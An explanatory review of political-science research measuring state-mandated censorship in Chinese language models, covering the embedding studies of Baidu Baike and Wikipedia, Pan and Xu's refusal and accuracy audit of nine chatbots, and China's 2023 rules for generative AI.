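# How political scientists measure political censorship in Chinese language models

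## Friction, flooding and China's rules for chatbots

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek are built on LLMs. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must keep them within the state's limits on political speech. Since 2021, a small group of political scientists, some of whom had spent years studying censorship on Chinese social media, have tried to measure how those limits affect chatbots' answers. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts studied models trained on a censored encyclopedia, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and a team writing in *Nature* in 2026 searched the training data of American models for state-written news.

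Social media had been easier to study, because a researcher could save a post and check later whether it was still there. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) did this with millions of posts from nearly 1,400 services in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, and found that censors removed posts that might bring people together to act but left up much criticism of the government. A chatbot's answer has no earlier version to compare it with. Suppose a user asks about Gao Yu, a Chinese journalist whom the authorities arrested, and the chatbot describes her as something else. The user can't tell from the answer why it is wrong. The developer may have trained the model to avoid discussing her. Its training text may hardly mention her, because censors had removed the mentions years before. Or the model may simply be weak and have guessed, as LLMs do about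 obscure people in any country.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use the word censorship only for restrictions that a government mandates and companies are compelled to carry out. Only deliberate steering by a model's developer clearly fits that definition. Gaps in the training text are left by earlier censorship, and a model's guess is not censorship.

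### Censorship that people can evade

Much of this work takes its theory from Roberts's *Censored* (2018), which begins with the question of why a capable state would tolerate a firewall that people can get around. China's Great Firewall blocks foreign websites, but anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad, can still reach them.

Roberts argues that censorship works more as a tax on information than as a ban, because it adds to the time, money and effort people need to get it. Most people have little interest in politics and plenty else to read, so if one article becomes slightly harder to reach, they read another. Incomplete censorship also spares the government some of the problems that complete censorship would cause. Roberts told Sarah Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that a country that trades with the world cannot easily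 shut information out, and that a central government that frightens everybody into silence stops hearing about grievances and local corruption.

She distinguishes three forms of censorship. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the Chinese state aims mostly at people with an audience, such as journalists and activists. Friction, such as the Great Firewall's block on Twitter, makes information harder to reach but doesn't punish those who reach it. Flooding crowds information out with other content. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017) that the government writes about 448 million social media comments a year under false identities. They found that the writers avoid arguing with sceptics and try to distract readers instead.

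In a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analyses in the book, only 5% had ever got around the Great Firewall. The share among internet users was nearer 8%, because four in ten respondents had never used the internet. Those who had not got around the firewall said they found it inconvenient, did not know how, or saw no reason to, and they seldom mentioned fear.

A survey like this cannot show whether the inconvenience deterred people or whether they would have stayed away anyway. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They recruited about 1,400 university students in Beijing and gave two-thirds of them free tools for getting past the firewall for 18 months. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the experiment, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes,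 and Behaviors?*, under 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used the tools to read foreign news.

So free access did little by itself, which is a problem for the simplest version of Roberts's argument, in which friction alone keeps readers out. But some students also received newsletters about foreign sites and quizzes with small cash prizes during the first four months. Their time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. They had apparently underrated what they were missing, which suggests that friction works best on people who don't know what it keeps from them. Chen and Yang conclude that demand for uncensored news was low but could rise, and that China's system could survive even if many more people got free access.

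Censorship that people notice can backfire. Roberts compared pairs of social media users who had written similar posts, one of which censors had removed. The users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the topic and to complain about censorship. When China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, people downloaded VPNs to get their pictures back. Many had no interest in politics, but once they had VPNs they soon moved on from pop stars to banned political material, according to Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* (2020). Roberts told Henry Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that visible censorship often silences people too, and that a government has to weigh this against the backlash.

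The theory gives researchers a reason to look beyond refusals when they study chatbots. A refusal at least shows the user that something is off limits, whereas a fluent answer that leaves out an arrest makes the arrest harder to discover, and the user may never notice the omission. Pan and Xu think even a refusal is less conspicuous than a missing web page, because it usually comes with an apology or an excuse.

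### Where censorship can enter a chatbot

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text taken mostly from the web. It cannot learn facts that this text lacks. Pan and Xu note that after decades of censorship, some subjects, especially protests, are largely missing from the Chinese text available for training. That text also contains propaganda. A company can therefore build a model with political gaps and leanings without intending to.

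Next, in post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers. Often, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. Developers everywhere use this stage to make models decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A developer in China can use the same methods on questions about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square.

Companies usually offer the finished model through a website or an app, where they can add filters, separate software that checks questions and answers and cuts off the ones it flags. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a 2026 interview with Rory Truex, Pan described running into what seems to have been such a filter while planning a family visit to the Great Wall. She wanted to know about tickets and times for the section at Mutianyu, but when her conversation with DeepSeek got to Mao Zedong, the whole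 chat disappeared.

Researchers can sometimes tell a filter from the effects of training. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these models without using the company's website. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, cites a study that ran DeepSeek-R1 this way and still found censorship, which must have come from the model itself. It is harder to tell whether that censorship came from pretraining or post-training.

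The state can also block foreign chatbots. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, about three months after its launch. This older form of friction makes the other controls more effective, because a gap in a domestic chatbot's answers matters less to someone who can ask a foreign one.

### Delegated enforcement and the Interim Measures

The Chinese government leaves most censorship to companies. Social media firms hire the censors, take direction from officials on what to remove, and risk fines if they do not comply. Researchers call this delegated enforcement, and Pan and Xu describe the same arrangement for LLMs, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, monitors the companies and the companies monitor their models. In Roberts's terms, the government controls the companies through fear, and the companies' censorship creates friction for users.

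The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Under Article 4, providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 4 also calls for more accurate and reliable output. A truthful answer about Tiananmen could meet the accuracy requirement but still count as harming the nation's image, and Article 4 does not rank the two requirements.

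Other articles cover each point at which censorship can enter. Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 20 lets the regulator call for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of content, so a chatbot company can't easily blame its users for what the model writes. Penalties under Article 21 range from a warning to suspension of the service, and a violation that amounts to a crime brings criminal liability.

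It is debatable how much political text the rules require developers to remove from pretraining data. The legal scholar Ge Chen, who wrote the China chapter of a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), argues that developers must in practice exclude politically sensitive text from the outset. Article 7 calls for data that is true, accurate, objective and diverse, but does not explicitly require this exclusion. Chen infers it by reading Article 7 together with Article 4.

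Article 17 requires any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The wording fits King, Pan and Roberts's finding a decade earlier that censors worried about collective action.

Under the technical standards for the assessment, as CEIAS describes them, the provider submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The cap on wrongful refusals suggests that the regulator does not want chatbots to refuse every question that touches on politics. However, CEIAS suspects that the companies write the harmless questions themselves, which would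 make the cap easy to meet.

The CAC checks whether companies follow its rules. Pan and Xu quote its public report on a campaign from April to July 2025. The CAC said that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. This is the regulator's own account of its success, but it shows what the CAC wanted from the companies.

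The latest official count of registered services is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing. Local offices had registered another 955 applications and features that draw directly on a model already on file. Filings have grown quickly, with 133 services completing the process in September and October 2026, compared with 238 in all of 2024.

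### Roberts and Pan on what AI changes

Truex asked Roberts and Pan how AI will affect the balance of power between authoritarian governments and their populations. Neither would give a simple answer, but Roberts thought the industry's structure helps censors for now. Social media had spread the production of information among millions of people, whereas a few companies run the best LLMs and everyone seems to go to them for answers, much as audiences once depended on a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT and control domestic models, and most people will use DeepSeek even if the technically skilled find alternatives. Roberts was unsure how long this concentration will last, since competition between companies could reverse it.

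Roberts's argument requires only that most people end up using a few models that the government can reach. That could be true even though the register lists 1,245 services, far more than a handful of television channels. Many smaller applications run on a larger company's model, and the number of services does not show how many people use each one.

Her other argument is about flooding. Truex asked whether the paid commenters of the "50 cent army" were obsolete now that software can write their posts. Roberts replied that such posts will still matter because they become training data for the next model. She pointed to the amount of government text online and to Russian efforts to put up large numbers of websites so that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would pick them up. In the book, flooding works by getting a reader's attention at the right moment, but an article in a training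 set can have an effect years later even if nobody has read it.

Pan doubted that a flood of cheap text would change much by itself. LLMs push the cost of producing information toward zero, she said, but people's attention is as limited as before, and somebody still has to attract it. For the same reason, she was less worried than many colleagues about experiments in which LLMs change people's political views. In a real election, every party would use the same tools to compete for the same voters.

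This argument is good for social media posts but weaker for chatbots, whose users have come with a question and are already paying attention. Pan conceded this when she called Roberts's point about centralisation "super important". She said that if people turn to a few models to learn about the world, whoever controls those models has a lot of influence.

Roberts's main reason for optimism was that Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which lets people retrain a model or disable parts of it to offset its political constraints. By her own theory, this may not help ordinary users much, because altering a model takes more skill than installing a VPN, which few people do. Making a model willing to discuss an event also doesn't supply facts that were never in its training text. But one skilled person can alter a model and share it with others.

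Pan said that nobody yet knows the net effect. A government can use LLMs to sort through what its citizens write, but the same models produce far more writing to sort. Roberts, crediting Eddie Yang, added that a state needs examples of sensitive posts to train software to recognise them, and that such examples are scarce where people censor themselves. The software may then seem to work well enough in quiet times but fail in a crisis, when people suddenly write things that were not in its training data.

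## Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia as training text

This line of research is older than ChatGPT. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with those trained on Baidu Baike, which it censors. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that much language software uses to represent words. A program learns a word's embedding from the words that appear near it, so "purse" ends up with numbers closer to those of "handbag" than to those of "airplane".

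Training embeddings on a large body of text is expensive, but companies and research groups publish their trained embeddings for anyone to download. The text is often Wikipedia, which is free and very large and covers most subjects. An engineer who builds a news app may therefore rely on the associations in an encyclopedia without having read any of it.

### A blocked encyclopedia and a censored one

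China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia intermittently for years and has blocked all of it since 19 May 2015. Harvard Magazine's *Wikipedia’s Fight Against Censorship* explains that a government could block a single article when Wikipedia used HTTP, but must block every article or none now that the site uses HTTPS, which is encrypted.

Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu, is open to mainland readers. Its users write the entries, but Baidu reviews every edit before publication and requires them to register their real names. On pages about political figures or the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Yang and Roberts tried to create entries for the "June Fourth Movement" and for Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 student protests, and got an error message each time.

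The blocks also weakened Wikipedia as a source of text. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that after an earlier block, contributors who were not blocked cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, apparently because they got less out of writing for a smaller community. The 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day, according to an estimate by Pan and Roberts cited in the encyclopedia study.

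Baidu Baike had 16 million entries by October 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Baidu built an encyclopedia with 16 times more Chinese entries*. Censorship was one reason for the gap, but Baidu also put its own encyclopedia near the top of its search results and gave editors points that they could exchange for prizes. One editor the newspaper interviewed, a fan of Korean pop music, had earned points by editing more than 30,000 entries.

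Developers have a practical reason to prefer Baidu Baike, the larger encyclopedia. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations*, produced the embeddings that Yang and Roberts used. They trained one set on 745 million tokens (roughly, words) of Baidu Baike and another on 223 million tokens of Wikipedia, then tested both on analogies, such as matching a country to its capital. The Baidu Baike embeddings solved 33% of the analogies about meaning, and the Wikipedia embeddings solved 24%. The friction that kept readers away from Wikipedia therefore also gave engineers a reason to train on the censored text, even if they had no interest in politics.

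### How to measure what a word is associated with

Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia on ten political categories. They expected Baidu Baike to be less favourable to freedom, democracy, elections, collective action and people whom the Communist Party denounces. They expected it to be more favourable to social control, surveillance, the Party itself, major events in Party history and leaders whom the Party praises.

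For most categories, three native speakers agreed on one representative word, such as "election". The researchers listed the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia's embeddings and kept those that belonged to the category as target words. For denounced people and historical events, they used names as the target words.

They then chose attribute words to compare with the targets. One list follows the themes of Party propaganda, with 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for chaos and decline. The other comes from a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese expressions and is much broader and noisier, with negative entries such as "stray livestock".

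Two sets of embeddings are not directly comparable, because one may lie further from the origin than the other, which distorts the angles between its words. Yang and Roberts therefore standardised each of the 300 dimensions by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They also dropped words that lacked an embedding in either encyclopedia, including six target words, so the method can't detect the most complete form of censorship, in which a word never appears.

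Cosine similarity measures how close two words are. It is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a target word t, a set of positive words A and a set of negative words B, the score is

s(t, A, B) = mean of cos(t, p) over all p in A − mean of cos(t, q) over all q in B

Suppose, using invented numbers and only one attribute word on each side, that "democracy" has a similarity of 0.28 to "stability" and 0.18 to "chaos" in the Wikipedia embeddings. Its score is the difference, 0.10. If the similarities in the Baidu Baike embeddings are 0.20 and 0.24, the score is −0.04, and the gap between the encyclopedias (Baidu Baike minus Wikipedia) is −0.14.

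For each category, Yang and Roberts averaged the target words' scores in each encyclopedia, then divided the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size. If the average gap were also −0.14 and the standard deviation 0.20, the effect size would be −0.7. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To test whether chance could explain a gap, they randomly reassigned the words' embeddings between the encyclopedias and checked how often a gap at least as large appeared in the expected direction.

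### What the embeddings showed

The table gives effect sizes relative to Wikipedia. A negative number means that Baidu Baike or the *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper Yang and Roberts used as a benchmark, was less favourable than Wikipedia. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less.

| Category | Expected | Baidu Baike, propaganda list | Baidu Baike, general list | *People's Daily*, propaganda list | *People's Daily*, general list |
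|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | − | −0.62* | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51* |
| Democracy | − | −0.50* | −0.56* | −0.40 | −0.97* |
| Elections | − | −0.27 | −0.33* | −0.43* | −0.91* |
| Collective action | − | −0.66* | −0.09 | −0.81* | −0.10 |
| Denounced people | − | −0.91* | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Social control | + | 0.70* | 0.68* | 0.82* | 0.58* |
| Surveillance | + | 0.09 | 0.73* | 0.31 | 0.84* |
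| Communist Party | + | 1.05* | 1.39* | 1.39* | 1.22* |
| Historical events | + | 0.14 | 0.27* | 0.29 | 0.22* |
| Extolled leaders | + | 0.59* | 1.17* | 1.51* | 1.29* |

Of the 20 comparisons between the encyclopedias, 18 went in the expected direction and 14 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. The categories are not fully independent, since "freedom and democracy" counts under both headings. The largest effect, for the Party, is based on only eight terms. The weak result for history may be due to the list of terms, which includes the Long March and the return of Hong Kong as well as the Great Leap Forward and June Fourth.

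The results departed most clearly from expectations for people whom the Party denounces. Baidu Baike associated them with chaos and decline more than Wikipedia did, as expected, but it was more favourable to them on the general list. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people to produce strong associations. They counted links to 18 of these people and found that Wikipedia had more for two-thirds of them, despite having far fewer entries overall.

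That explains a weak result better than a reversed one. The p-value on the general list was 0.99 in a one-sided test, so a test in the opposite direction would have been significant. Perhaps an entry that omits a dissident's arrest reads more pleasantly than one that describes it, but the study does not test this. The category also combines dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo with Mao's widow Jiang Qing and her allies, whom the Party denounces openly and at length.

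### From embeddings to news headlines

A difference between embeddings matters more if it changes what software does, so Yang and Roberts built programs that classify news headlines as positive or negative. The programs all learned from the same labels and differed only in their embeddings. Yang and Roberts and their assistants labelled about 2,600 headlines from the Chinese news platform Toutiao for training, and about 9,200 from Google News, all containing target words, for testing.

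Overall accuracy was nearly the same. The best method, a small neural network, reached 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, and Baidu Baike was also slightly ahead with the two simpler methods. An engineer who checked only accuracy would have picked Baidu Baike without noticing anything wrong.

The errors, however, leaned in different directions. Programs using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about Party leaders more positively, than programs using Wikipedia's. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could have democracy like Taiwan's. A program using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated it negative, while the human coders and the Wikipedia version rated it positive. Wikipedia's embeddings also had a slant, leading a program to rate a headline blaming freedom for "cancel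 culture" as positive when the coders and the Baidu Baike version rated it negative.

These effects were smaller and less consistent than the differences between the embeddings. The estimated shift in ratings for freedom fell from −0.13 with the simplest method to −0.04 with the neural network. Surveillance, social control and the Party showed little or no difference. When Yang and Roberts added neutral headlines, the neural network no longer showed a significant gap on freedom, democracy, elections or collective action, though it still favoured Party leaders. They consider their conclusions "largely intact", which seems too strong for the democratic ideas. They also expected similar problems in more advanced models such as Google's BERT and Baidu's ERNIE, but did not test any.

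### How much of the gap is censorship?

Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of censorship from those of the other differences between the encyclopedias. Of these differences, size is probably the least troublesome. A smaller corpus gives noisier embeddings, but noise alone would probably not make democracy look worse and the Party look better.

Authorship is a bigger problem. In 2013 Jason Ng matched thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their mainland counterparts for *Who's the Boss?*, a report from Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group. By then, most of Chinese Wikipedia's writers and readers were in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora. These writers might describe democracy more warmly than mainland writers even if nobody censored either group. Comparisons with the *People's Daily* can't separate the effects of authorship and censorship, because it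 is both a mainland publication and a state one. Genre is an unlikely explanation, though, because Baidu Baike resembles the *People's Daily* despite being an encyclopedia rather than a newspaper.

Regional vocabulary also complicates the comparison. The mainland encyclopedias in Ng's data listed the film *500 Days of Summer* under a different Chinese title, so it seemed to be missing from them. Li and colleagues converted traditional characters to simplified ones before training, but this alone does not remove such differences. All ten of Yang and Roberts's categories are political, so their results don't measure how far the two encyclopedias diverge on subjects such as food or sport. A nonpolitical control category would have helped.

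Ng found signs that the differences reflected more than regional taste. Wikipedia's article on the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei was over 20,000 characters long and Baidu Baike's was about 2,000, although Baidu Baike's articles in the sample were longer on average. But Ng warned that a short article might reflect less interest on the mainland or its writers' caution. Ng also noted that Baidu Baike had copied some passages from Wikipedia. Copying makes the two texts more alike, so it would hide part of any political difference between them.

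Censorship partly determines who writes each encyclopedia, because the blocks drove mainland readers and writers away from Wikipedia. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the combined effect of blocking, review and self-censorship than of what Baidu's reviewers do to entries, though it doesn't give a percentage for either.

Engineers also have no obvious target when they correct the embeddings. To remove gender bias, they can at least try to make "doctor" equally close to "man" and "woman", but there is no agreed distance between "democracy" and "chaos". Yang and Roberts can define unbiased text only as text from which nobody has excluded ideas in advance, and they concede that it is hard to work out afterwards what is missing.

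### Data flows in both directions

Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in a later essay, *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, that AI carries political influence both ways between autocracies and democracies. Censored text and propaganda can affect AI built in democracies, while text from democracies can improve the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression.

Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a developer who needs Chinese text must take most of it from an internet that the government controls. Yang reports that ChatGPT, when asked why Mao was a great leader, praised him more in Chinese than in English. That result comes from a single leading question, but Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, have since studied the effect of state media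 systematically. In January 2026 Baidu launched AI-translated versions of its encyclopedia in English and four other languages, so its text is no longer available only in Chinese.

When people censor themselves, the state's censorship software has few sensitive posts to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang finds that the software's accuracy falls as repression increases, especially in political crises.

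Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. Training on more posts from the censored internet barely improved the software's performance. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where people had written more freely about similar subjects, improved it significantly. The scoring model may itself miss some of the same posts, because a company working under censorship built it.

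Foreign data doesn't completely solve the problem. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. Law advises Chinese users abroad to write plainly to avoid giving censors examples of these phrases. But censors don't always need many examples, because a list of keywords may be enough once they know the subject. After a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality in September 2025, posts about living to 150 spiked on Chinese platforms, and censors soon suppressed them.

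Even with better data, censors would still have to choose how cautious to be. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that any such system needs a threshold for deciding what counts as a threat. A low threshold punishes harmless people and causes resentment, while a high one misses real opponents. According to Law, human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

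## Pan and Xu's audit of nine models

Pan and Xu put the same 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine finished LLMs and compared the answers of models developed in China with those of models developed elsewhere. Researchers call this kind of study an audit. Pan and Xu studied the models' output, whereas Yang and Roberts studied the text that goes into language software.

Every question is "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, law or other topic. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. About half (74) come from Chinese Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Another 57 come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China for 2015 to 2022, and 14 from King, Pan and Roberts's studies of events that censors removed from social media. The topics range from the 1989 crackdown to a boycott of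 the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*.

Pan and Xu labelled 30 of the questions as less sensitive. They excluded dissidents and repressive events, used their own judgement for the rest, and then checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about each topic. The 30 include Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Some choices are debatable. The Great Chinese Famine counts as less sensitive, but the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it, does not.

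The four China models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The five non-China models were Meta's Llama2, a variant called Llama2-uncensored, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2025. Pan and Xu held 100 conversations with each model except Ernie Bot, and asked all 145 questions once in each conversation, in random order. They questioned Ernie Bot only in Chinese and could not get 100 conversations at every setting they tried.

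Pan and Xu also tested five of the models at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and changing it made almost no difference to how often the models refused. DeepSeek, for example, refused 36% of the questions at both temperatures.

### How they coded the answers

Pan and Xu measured refusals, length and accuracy. Annotators first identified the phrases models used when they declined to answer. Pan and Xu then searched the responses for keywords such as "sorry" and "I cannot", with a limit of 100 characters, and also counted the rare empty responses as refusals. This method agreed with human and LLM judgements more than 90% of the time. But the keywords include "I do not know", so a model that lacked the information could be counted as refusing.

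Pan and Xu measured the length of a response by counting the characters the user would see. They left out the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

Pan and Xu measured accuracy by whether a response conveyed the key components of the correct answer. For Gao Yu, these were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. For *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, they were that it is a novel and who wrote it. A response that conveyed none of the key components was "completely inaccurate". This coding agreed with human judges 83% of the time, noticeably less often than the coding of refusals. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of this measure because those models sometimes answered Chinese questions in English, and translating the answers back could have introduced errors.

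The accuracy measure builds on Roberts's idea of friction. Pan and Xu treat a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it makes the correct information harder to get. They acknowledge that such answers can also come from hallucination, in which a model generates false claims about a subject that appears little in its training data. The measure is therefore better at capturing the effect on users than at identifying censorship.

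### What the models refused and what they got wrong

The table shows the results for questions in Chinese, calculated from the regression results and character counts in Pan and Xu's supplement. Ranges span the results at different temperatures.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average characters | Average characters without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 172 | 337 |
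| DeepSeek | 36% | 21–23% | 265–279 | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 180–184 | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 422 | 447 |
| Llama2 | 1.3% | – | 315 | 318 |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2.8% | – | 319 | 328 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6–7% | 513–518 | 513–518 |
| GPT-4 | 1.6–2.4% | 10–11% | 377–387 | 382–390 |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 8% | 965–998 | 965–998 |

Even ChatGLM, which refused least often of the China models, refused more than three times as often as any non-China model. BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues such as Xinjiang and Tibet, then protests and civil associations, religion, sovereignty and freedom of expression. It rarely refused questions about historical events or Chinese leaders and policies. Refusal rates for the other China models followed roughly the same order by topic.

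Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about Wei Jingsheng, one China model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist, and added that everyone must obey the law. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. A China model asked about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully to create "a clean space".

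Fabrication means that the model makes something up. One China model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, even though the question had identified him as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. We can't tell from this answer whether the developer had steered the model away from Liu or the model simply knew nothing about him.

### Where the evidence is weaker

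Pan and Xu's supplement describes the China models as significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, but its regression table supports this only for Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were each about two percentage points worse than GPT-3.5, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Both gave completely inaccurate answers slightly less often than GPT-4.

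BaiChuan scores well partly because it refused 60% of the questions. Only 8% of its responses count as completely inaccurate, so that figure cannot include the refusals. If the 8% is a share of all responses, as the paper's wording suggests, then about one in five of the answers BaiChuan actually gave were completely inaccurate. The same calculation gives about one in three for DeepSeek and about one in ten for ChatGLM, which remains close to GPT-4.

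The evidence on length is weaker still. Refusals are short, so a model that refuses often will have a low average length even if its other answers are full. Once Pan and Xu removed the refusals, DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's, and ChatGLM's were longer. BaiChuan's were slightly longer than the Llama models'. Only Ernie Bot's answers were still shorter than those of every non-China model.

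Pan and Xu correctly report that the China models still give shorter answers on average, but most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. Without GPT-4o, the China models average about 360 characters and the others about 390. Length also differs greatly among OpenAI's own models, so it reflects a developer's preferred style more than censorship.

### Three tests of other explanations

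The China models might refuse more often for reasons other than regulation. Their developers may have trained them on different text, built them for customers with different tastes, or had less money and computing power. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to test these explanations.

Pan and Xu first tested whether Chinese training text caused the refusals. If it did, a model should refuse more often when the question is in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between China and non-China models. This suggests that the language of the training text cannot explain the whole difference between the two groups.

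The comparison assumes that a model answers English questions mainly from what it learned from English text. But models carry over some of what they learn from one language to another, so gaps in Chinese text could also affect answers in English. The English questions are also sometimes blunter. They ask about the "protests and massacre" in Tiananmen Square where the Chinese ones ask about the "June Fourth incident", and about the "50 Cent Party" where the Chinese ones ask about "internet commentators". If the blunter wording led to extra refusals in English, the comparison understates how much language matters.

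Next, Pan and Xu looked at the 30 less-sensitive questions, on which a generally cautious or incapable model should also do badly. The China models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the non-China models narrowed. Answers were also similar in length, except for GPT-4o's. This is the best of the three tests because it shows that the China models can discuss Chinese politics at some length but become reluctant when the topic is sensitive.

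However, Pan and Xu had checked that information about the less-sensitive topics was available on Baidu, so Chinese training text on them is likely to be plentiful. Many of these topics are also famous, and a weak model will have learned more about Mao Zedong than about Liu Feiyue, who founded a human rights website. A lack of training text could therefore produce some of the same pattern, especially since "I do not know" counts as a refusal. All 145 questions are also about politics in a broad sense, so the audit doesn't show how often the models refuse non-political questions.

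Finally, Pan and Xu compared models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The one earlier China model, a version of ChatGLM, refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the China models released afterwards. Refusal rates for the non-China models changed little over the same period. This is consistent with the rules making companies more cautious, but it depends on a single early model. ChatGLM also had academic origins, which Pan and Xu say may explain its openness. And since it already refused more questions than the non-China models did, the Interim Measures can't be the only cause of the gap between China and non-China models.

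The first two tests rely on refusals and length, so they reveal little about complete inaccuracy, the measure that gaps in the training text would probably affect most. Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulation and the models' behaviour. They say the other explanations may account for part of the gap but not all of it. Even if companies steer their models deliberately, the audit cannot show whether the companies are responding to the Interim Measures, older censorship rules or private instructions from officials.

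### Chatbots as people use them

Pan and Xu questioned the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program query a model directly and can bypass the filters on a company's website or app. When they tried some services by hand, they found that censorship could also affect a whole conversation or account. Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased the conversation. DeepSeek refused to answer a travel question from Pan about the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suspect the reason was an inscription praising Mao on the rocks nearby.

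Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied such filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbot sites, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and decrypted the traffic that reached their own browser. They found filters on the question, the web search and the answer. When they asked who leads China, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen named Xi Jinping, but the site replaced the answer with a content warning. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked only 14. An audit through an API could miss much of this filtering.

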